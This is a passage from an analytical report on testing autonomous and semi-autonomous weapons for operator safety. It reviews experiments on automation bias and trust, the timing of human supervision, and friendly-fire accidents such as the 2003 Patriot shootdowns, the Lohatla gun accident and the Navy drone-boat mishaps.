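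The Air Force and DARPA have also converted several standard F-16s so that AI can fly them. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA (2026) announced in July that flights had begun at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, but did not report the number of flights or any results. The programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and whether it could be trusted in modern war. The plan is to test several AI agents in flight and eventually have human pilots direct teams of uncrewed aircraft.

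The Air Force's two prototype uncrewed combat aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. First flights mainly test whether an aircraft flies and lands safely, so testers cannot use them to estimate an error rate for decisions to attack. Flying without a safety pilot avoids risking that person's life, but it also means nobody in the cockpit can notice and correct odd behaviour. If the prototypes together flew 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3 per 1,000 hours, provided that the hours were representative and the software stayed the same.

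The Patriot is one of the few ground weapons for which the size of the test programme can be compared with what happened later. Its pre-war tracking exercises included tens of live aircraft passes. Suppose there were 50, and that friendly aircraft flew within range of a battery 20,000 times during the 2003 war. Two shootdowns would be a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 50 passes would have had about a 0.5% chance of revealing a fault that rare, even if they had matched wartime conditions exactly.

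## Experiments on people working with autonomous systems

When trials are too few to reveal a rare fault, armed forces often count on a human supervisor to catch it in service. Experiments can show how far that reliance is justified. Researchers give participants a task and a machine that is sometimes wrong, then record what the participants think of the machine, whether they follow it and how quickly they act.

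### Measuring trust and measuring reliance

Questionnaires are the simplest way to measure trust. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, for example, asks users to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from one to seven. Some statements are about how well the user understands the system, and others are about how well the system performs. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

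They also divide trust into three types: trust that a system is competent, that it will follow laws and norms, and that it supports the user's own goals. A single total score would not show, for example, that a soldier thinks a drone is good at finding tanks but doubts that its designers gave much thought to the people launching it.

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, varying the features of the AI he described. They trusted it more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. But the officers were judging descriptions, so their answers do not show whether they would notice a real system's mistakes.

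To learn how people work with an autonomous system, researchers have to watch them use it. They can count how often users accept or override its decisions and time how long they take. Eye tracking shows whether a supervisor looked at the right part of the screen, but not whether the supervisor understood it. Testers can check understanding by pausing a drone simulation, hiding the screens and asking what each drone is doing and what it will do next. To measure workload, they can ask people how hard they are working, or give them a second task and see when their performance on it drops.

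DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put AI in control of the X-62A, also looked for physical signs of trust. In 2021 DARPA described flights in an L-29 jet trainer with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilot's physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands, so the pilot in the rear seat had the impression that the AI was flying. This is a safe way to study pilots in real flight, but a racing heart may mean that the pilot distrusts the AI or only that the turn is physically demanding. The readings are more useful alongside something the pilot does, such as breaking off another task to check on the AI.

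### Why a high trust score is not enough

Suppose a weapon recommends 100 targets to each of two crews, and 90 of the recommendations are right. Each crew rates its trust in the weapon at six out of seven on a questionnaire and follows 89 of the recommendations.

| | Weapon right | Weapon wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A follows | 88 | 1 |
| Crew A overrides | 2 | 9 |
| Crew B follows | 80 | 9 |
| Crew B overrides | 10 | 1 |

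Crew A makes the right decision 97 times and crew B 81 times. Crew B follows nine of the ten wrong recommendations, which is overreliance, or automation bias. It also rejects ten correct recommendations, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Neither the trust score nor the overall rate of agreement distinguishes the two crews, so testers need to measure how often a crew follows the weapon's wrong recommendations and how often it overrides the correct ones.

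People can die when operators trust a system that is wrong or reject one that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the second mistake, the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

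The more reliable a weapon is, the harder it is for a supervisor to override it only when it is wrong. Suppose a missile-defence battery wrongly decides to fire once in 1,000 engagements, and its supervisor stops 80% of the wrong engagements and 1% of the right ones. Over 10,000 engagements, the supervisor stops eight wrong ones and about 100 right ones. Fewer than one stop in ten is correct, and each of the others could let a missile through. A crew that learned this from experience might reasonably become slower to intervene, even when it should.

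### An aircraft identification task in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject. It recruited 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 from each of nine countries that included the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

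In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. In their view, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more understand its limits.

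The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain because only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. A more basic problem is that the main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows reliance but not overreliance. People who changed their answers 25% of the time might have been correcting their own mistakes.

Horowitz and Kahn examined whether participants who had done badly in the practice rounds improved their answers when they changed them. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the relevant changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one and half did the reverse, while nearly 70% were improvements among those with the most background. This is better evidence that background helps people use advice well, though it concerns only part of the sample.

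Describing the AI as extensively tested made people only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers. The description had more effect on people who already trusted AI, while those with less trust mostly kept to their general opinion of it. An army that wants its crews to rely on a weapon only as much as the evidence justifies therefore can't assume that a summary of the test results will be enough.

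People also relied more on AI advice when they were worse at the task. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public partly by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but their next study gave them one. Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

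They concentrated on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the public 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1% and 15.0 to 21.3%, do not overlap. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0%, which are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

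This experiment also shows that trust scores can be a poor guide to whether people will follow wrong advice. On a scale from zero to one, the cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Within each group, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice either.

Why the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt it, because a person's background in AI did not significantly predict overreliance once they had accounted for which group the person was in. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the public got 52%, little better than chance. Someone who is only guessing has good reason to accept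 advice from a well-tested system. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and AI gave advice in about 44% of rounds overall, so about 520 of the cadets' easier rounds should have included advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust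 of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (Another table in the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the difference is more reliable than the exact rates.) Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence. But the researchers set the advisers' accuracy at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The result shows that cadets believe what they hear about testing, which would protect them if the test report were accurate but mislead them if it were not.

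### Targeting advice for serving personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Israeli researchers, describes two experiments with a detailed replica of an AI system that the military uses to help choose targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part tended towards algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

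Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is evidently the same work, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have often assumed, without evidence, that soldiers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations.

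The finding counts against that assumption, but it does not settle how well soldiers catch mistakes, because comparing approval rates for human and AI advice shows only which source people prefer. In a hypothetical experiment, soldiers might approve 70% of the bad strikes recommended by an officer and 60% of those recommended by an AI. They would be averse to the algorithm but still approve most of its errors. An experiment therefore also needs cases in which the right answer is known. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study with clear limitations.

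In 2024, the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran experiments in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, sometimes with the help of AI that labels objects on the screen, for example as a person or a vehicle. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports that the labels made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes, where participants felt sure of what they could see.

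That fits the results from the aircraft task, where people who could do the job themselves relied less on advice. It also means that simple scenes are unlikely to reveal overreliance. A crew is most likely to depend on the weapon's label when it cannot check the target itself, such as at night, in dust or at long range. Tests should therefore include scenes in which the operator can barely make out the target and the label is wrong.

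### What reduces overreliance

Many designers hope that explanations will make machines easier to supervise. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. But reducing aversion means people accept more advice, which helps only if that additional advice is good.

Explanations can also make overreliance worse. Razin and Alexander review research in which people decided whether to trust an AI from a rough general impression of it, instead of examining each explanation critically. Even an empty explanation can reassure users who are not highly motivated to check it. Other explanations add to an operator's workload and cause confusion, so that people trust a good system too little. An explanation that oversimplifies how the system reached its decision can either raise or lower trust.

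Displaying the machine's confidence has a similar weakness. If a weapon labels a vehicle "enemy tank, 90%", the crew needs such labels to be right nine times out of ten. Common methods of estimating a detector's performance tend to overestimate it when conditions change, so the display could be most misleading when the crew needs it most.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. For a drone that waits for approval, designers could show the operator the camera image first, ask what the vehicle is, and only then reveal the AI's label. Both aircraft experiments used this order, which may have limited overreliance because participants had already committed to an answer. But asking the operator first takes time that a missile-defence crew does not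 have.

The difference between 8.3% and 18.2% is large, but it is weaker evidence about training than it looks, because people were not randomly assigned to four years at West Point. A direct test would randomly assign half of a group of soldiers to practice with a machine that makes realistic mistakes, then compare how often each half followed wrong advice a few months later.

Training can also increase overreliance, as it did for the Patriot crews of 2003. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures tell soldiers to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with individual bias. An experiment that leaves out those procedures would not detect this problem. They suggest testing whole teams in the laboratory.

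### Supervising several weapons and stopping one in time

In all the experiments with advice, nothing happens until the person decides, which limits what the experiments can show about autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon goes ahead with an attack unless its supervisor stops it. Following bad advice is an error of commission. Failing to act when no alarm sounds is an error of omission, as when a supervisor does not notice that a drone has turned towards a friendly truck. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

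Such a supervisor can stop a mistaken attack only if there is enough time to step in. Suppose a drone starts its attack 1,000 metres from a friendly truck and flies at 40 metres per second. It will hit the truck in 25 seconds, and to turn away it must receive the order to stop at least five seconds before impact. The supervisor needs eight seconds to recognise the truck and press the button, and the radio link takes another second. That leaves 11 seconds to notice that something is happening.

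A supervisor watching one drone can probably stop an attack in time. A supervisor who watches six drones in turn, for five seconds each, returns to the same drone every 30 seconds. The supervisor will stop an attack by that drone if it starts while they are looking at it or in the 11 seconds before they next look. That covers 16 of every 30 seconds, so the supervisor will be too late 47% of the time.

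An alert at the start of each attack would remove most of this delay. But if three drones began attacks at the same moment, checking them one after another would take 24 seconds, and the order to the third would arrive too late. Supervisors may also learn to ignore alerts if nearly all of them announce correct attacks.

A common way to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle is to compare how long each can be left alone with how long it needs attention. If a drone can fly unattended for 50 seconds and then needs ten seconds of the operator's time, one person can handle at most six, because each drone takes ten seconds of every 60. This estimate works for routine tasks that can wait their turn, but it is a poor guide to safety because a mistaken attack must be stopped immediately, and the conditions that cause one drone to make an error may affect all six at once.

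Testers should report how often supervisors were too late as well as their average time. Supervisors who had 20 seconds and took 12 on average would still be too late in about 5% of attacks if their times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds.

Time is also a problem with semi-autonomous weapons. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of those 50 would need more than eight hours. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review suggestions from Lavender, a system that identifies suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect, and they attribute the way Israel used the system to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

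### From the laboratory to the battlefield

The people in these experiments were in no danger. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. A real supervisor may watch a screen for hours without incident, then have seconds to act while afraid and short of sleep. Fear might make people check more carefully or rely more on the machine, and a short survey cannot show which.

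The rate of mistakes is also unrealistically high. In the aircraft task, about half of the advice was wrong. If only one piece of advice in 1,000 had been wrong, the 236 cadets would have met just two or three mistakes in all 2,360 rounds, too few to study. But frequent mistakes keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make significantly more errors of overreliance with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments in which the machine is often wrong are therefore likely to make supervisors look better than they would be with a weapon that rarely makes mistakes.

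The researchers answer some of these objections. They chose cadets because many will become senior officers, and they would like to repeat the experiment with sergeants, older officers and other services. They also note that most earlier studies of automation bias did not involve military tasks. These are fair reasons to do the experiments, but a cadet's survey answers still do not measure how a crew will behave in combat.

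Testers could test supervisors under more realistic conditions by hiding a single mistake late in a long simulated shift. If 59 supervisors each faced one such mistake and all stopped it, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missed mistakes would be 5%. Each supervisor could take part only once, because anyone who had caught one planted mistake would be watching for the next.

Even a good experimental result could understate how often mistaken attacks would get through. Suppose a drone starts to attack a friendly vehicle once in 1,000 missions, and supervisors in an experiment miss 5% of planted mistakes. Multiplying the two rates gives one completed attack in 20,000 missions, but only if supervisors catch the drone's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. They may catch fewer, because they often see the target through the same camera as the drone. If dust makes the drone misidentify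 a friendly truck as a tank, the supervisor may make the same mistake. If supervisors missed half of the mistaken attacks for this reason, the rate would be one in 2,000.

The Department of Defense considers its measures for teams of people and autonomous machines immature. In its 2025 guidebook, it warns that questionnaires are not enough, that reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters, and that current methods do not establish how to measure a team's effectiveness. It also cautions that its methods assume people respond predictably, which they may not do under stress. For weapons that a person supervises, it advises testing whether the system can detect a problem and alert the supervisor, and whether the supervisor then responds effectively. It does not specify how quickly the supervisor must respond or how many missed mistakes are acceptable.

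## Accidents, friendly fire and safety records in service

Experiments cannot reproduce the fear, broken equipment and missing information that crews face in war. Accidents in service can involve all three, and investigators sometimes reconstruct these accidents in detail, as they did after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003.

### How a Patriot crew came to fire at a Tornado

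The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado's crew were returning to base at night after a mission over Iraq. They checked the switches of their IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device that answers radio queries automatically so that friendly forces can recognise the aircraft. It had a fault that they did not know about.
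2. As the jet began its descent, its flight path matched the criteria in the Patriot's computer for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
3. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply.
4. The crew fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

People, not the weapon, decided to fire. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it means that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about friendly aircraft beyond what their own radar showed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure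 was largely automatic, which made the crews' trained trust in the software more dangerous.

The British board named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot or how the Army used it. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have reflected what Iraq had. This was a failure of validation, and training had the same weakness because it covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms.

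Some of the missing safeguards might not have worked anyway. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board counted this as a factor. But the board also thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, in which case it might not have responded in either mode.

The British board of inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, says they had less than ten seconds. His figure comes from a discussion of ballistic missiles, though the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The board had the jet's data recorder and witness statements, so its figure is probably more accurate. With a minute, the crew could have waited a little, and the board believed the Patriot would probably then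 have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

The American investigation reached a narrower conclusion. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. Both accounts can be true, but an air force that read only the American one might repair its IFF sets without changing the Patriot's criteria.

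### The second shootdown and the tests that had warned of it

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile. A second battery's agreement is weak confirmation if both run the same software on similar radar data. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its published summary did not explain how they had done so or why the batteries misidentified the jet.

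Hawley reports that a series of earlier operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors but never tested that assumption.

The operators were poorly prepared to do so. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley describes crews who were good at routine drills and so believed they were ready for combat. Test reports had tended to dismiss problems with human performance as training issues to be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

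The Army tried to fix these problems with new software and a new command post, which it tested in 2006. Soldiers completed their training for the test without reaching the required level of performance. Hawley judged that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still far too common during the test. The request to release the software nevertheless stated that the system was fine and mostly ignored the operators' difficulties.

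In a third incident in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. Testing a weapon alone would miss the risk to its operators from a mistaken attack by their own side.

### The anti-aircraft gun in South Africa

The 2007 accident at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa was probably not a case of a robot killing its own crew, though commentators describe it that way more readily than any other accident. On 12 October, soldiers there lined up eight 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets. The gun at the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left and fired a burst along the line. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

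The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) reported early theories about the cause, including a software glitch. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, makes a glitch less likely. The gun has an electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries, but that day the crews were using manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp it in position.

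In January 2008 a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and a new operational test before the army accepted the guns again.

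Some people dispute whether that is the whole explanation. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police agree with the board that software was not at fault, but that Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, argues that somebody was negligent. He believes that the end-stops, which physically keep a gun from turning too far, were not in place. The length of the burst is also uncertain. Lekota told parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Engelbrecht reports eight shells in two seconds. Politicsweb's *Lindiwe Sisulu must release Lohatlha report* shows that in 2011 the government told parliament the board's findings were too sensitive to include in its reply.

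The case is therefore poor evidence about autonomy, but it does support the use of simple physical limits. If Young is right, an end-stop would have saved the gunners whether a broken pin, a software fault or a careless operator made the gun swing.

### The US Navy's drone boats

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a Californian harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether it came from a person or a malfunction.

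In July, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled one at high speed and vaulted over its deck. Nobody was aboard either boat. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to the Reuters report, published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

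More than a dozen drone boats that relied on Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, had already failed in a Navy exercise that May. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Wall Street Journal saw the report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's article. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

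None of these boats was choosing targets. An engine endangered the captain during a tow, which a simulated mission would probably leave out. A switch that disconnects the engine whenever the boat is under tow would deal with that hazard, wherever the command to the engine came from.

A year later, similar boats were in combat. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the rescue was made by a drone boat from Saronic, one of the two builders involved in the July collision. Janes reports that the crew were two Army aviators who had come down near Oman, and that three of Saronic's boats attacked an Iranian naval base in July 2026. Using a drone boat for the rescue was a benefit because no rescuers had to enter dangerous waters. A remotely steered boat would have spared them too, so the rescue is little evidence for the value of autonomy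 in particular.

### Friendly fire in the air since 2024

In three incidents between December 2024 and December 2026, American or Kuwaiti forces shot down five US fighter jets. All nine people aboard survived. There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon chose the target in any of the incidents.

| Date | Aircraft lost | Who fired | What is known about automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | One F/A-18 | The US cruiser Gettysburg | The ship took the jet for a Houthi missile |
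| March 2026 | Three F-15Es | Kuwaiti forces, reportedly a fighter pilot | A person probably chose the targets |
| December 2026 | One F-16 | Another US aircraft | Investigation still open |

New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* compares the Gettysburg case to the Patriot shootdowns. The cases are similar because the ship also mistook an aircraft for a missile. But sailors can make that mistake without a computer, so the similarity does not show that automation caused it.

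The Kuwaiti case shows how quickly people can blame a machine. On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of the jets to "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that suggests a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then cited people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report that a single jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. If these reports are right, a human pilot made the same mistake three times in one engagement. CENTCOM would not comment on the fighter's role.

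One of the drones in that attack hit a base and killed six Americans, so holding fire to protect friendly jets would also have been risky.

Enemy action may also have contributed. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian pilots say they flew into Kuwait to attack an American camp and that their intrusion caused the confusion. Their claim should be treated with caution because Iranian state television broadcast it. It does show that an enemy could provoke friendly fire, the danger Senator Gallego described, without deceiving an AI.

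A U.S. F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since announced it will use that term instead of "friendly fire". Anyone compiling these incidents will now have to search for both terms.

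### A system that takes over to save the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a safety system that plays no part in choosing targets, has the strongest record of autonomy protecting its users. The US Air Force has installed it on many of its F-16s since 2014 and later added a version to the F-35. The system is a form of runtime assurance, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller.

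The system compares the jet's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain. It keeps calculating the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. Only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground does the system fly the manoeuvre itself, and it then hands control back to the pilot. Older systems only sounded a warning, which cannot help an unconscious pilot. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The system pulled the jet out while his instructor was calling on him to recover.

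The main design problem was avoiding needless interventions. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that took control during an attack could endanger them or lead them to switch it off. The designers therefore ranked their aims: first do no harm, then do not get in the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. Test pilots flew low over mountains and dived at the ground, and judged whether the system had intervened when they could still have recovered safely themselves. If a jet is losing 200 metres of height every second, a system that acts two seconds too early intervenes 400 metres too high, and would interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to end safely.

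By 2019 the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes both jets, had credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later counts are higher. Lockheed Martin benefits from a high count, but a save is fairly easy to check because flight recorders show where the jet was heading and whether the pilot was trying to change course. A few of those pilots might still have recovered by themselves.

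Recognizing targets is much harder than avoiding the ground. Tanks move and can be disguised, and a tank-hunting drone must hit them and avoid other objects, whereas the ground stays where the map shows it and a jet must always avoid it. The ground-collision system's record is therefore no reason to expect the same reliability from target recognition.

### What is known from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced more experience with attack drones than any test range could, but very little of it is public in a form that testers can use. The relevant technology is autonomous final guidance, in which an operator flies a small drone by radio, picks a target on the video screen and locks on. Software then follows the target in the image and steers the drone through the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target. Its hit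 rate therefore shows only how well software can follow a vehicle, and testers can't use it to judge how well software would choose targets.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote that autonomous guidance raises drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is hard to check because there is no public count of the launches behind it. For example, crews may save their guided drones for clear targets in good weather, which would make the guidance look better than it is.

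If the estimate were right, drone crews could be safer, because enemy forces hunt the people who launch drones. A crew needs an average of 6.7 launches per hit at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%, so it could achieve the same number of hits with about a fifth of the time at launch sites. Commanders might instead attack five times as many targets, which would leave crews as exposed as before. No good public count exists of how often these drones have locked on to the wrong vehicle or hurt their own side.

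Reports of failures are just as incomplete. Ukrainian forces stopped using an Anduril drone in 2024 because of problems with it, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The company says such setbacks are typical of weapons development. The drone boats Ukraine has used successfully in the Black Sea are mostly remote-controlled, as Dawn notes, though their success is sometimes credited to autonomy.

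### Why accident reports do not give accident rates

A single accident is enough to prove that something can happen. The Tornado inquiry identified a silent IFF fault, overly broad criteria and an isolated crew, and testers can now recreate that combination on purpose. To say how often it would happen, they would also need to know how many times the weapon had a chance to fail. For the Patriot in 2003, the answer depends heavily on what they count:

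| What the two shootdowns are compared with | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Times a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft | Millions | About 1 in a million or less |

Hawley calls the 18% unacceptable. The Defense Science Board uses the larger numbers to explain why even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown. Those numbers are more relevant to an airman who wants to know the risk of a flight, though many of the flights counted never came within range of a Patriot. A crew with a hostile symbol on the screen needs a figure closer to the 18%, but 11 engagements are too few to measure it well, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

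Companies tend to publish operating hours without failure counts. Anduril told Reuters that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not say how those flights went, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. The hours alone are compatible with very different failure rates. If 2,000 representative hours included no dangerous failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 1.5 per 1,000 hours. If they included 20, the observed rate would be 10 per 1,000 hours.

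Even serious accidents reach the public slowly. The US military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. The database's entry on the capsized support boat, *Incident 1561* (2026), dates from a year after the accident and relies on a single press report.

Near misses are even harder to find, although they are much more common than deaths and testers would learn more from them. The South African army discovered sheared pins in ten of its guns only because it checked them after nine people had died. For a supervised weapon, the most useful near misses are those in which the crew caught a wrong target in time. If armed forces recorded every such case, along with the hours of use, they could estimate how often supervision works in service instead of inferring it from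 experiments and past failures.

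## What evidence would show that operators are no less safe

Investigators can often find out how a weapon hurt its own side, but an accident report does not show whether the crew would have been safer with a different weapon. To learn that, an army has to compare injury rates, and it first has to decide what to compare.

### Turning the claim into something testable

The claim that autonomy does not make operators less safe is too vague to test. For the tank-hunting drone, a testable version might be that the people who launch it, supervise it or work beside it suffer fewer than 3 deaths or serious injuries per 10,000 operator-hours, compared with 2 for crews using remotely controlled drones on the same missions. An operator-hour is one person working with the weapon for one hour. Each part of the testable version is a choice that can change the result.

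The army should count harm to the soldier who carries batteries to the launch site as well as the one watching the screen. It should include harm caused by the enemy. Counting only injuries from the drone's own warhead would miss crews who died because the drone failed or because they relied on it too much. But enemy fire also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the drone, so the army should report the injuries that the drone itself inflicts separately.

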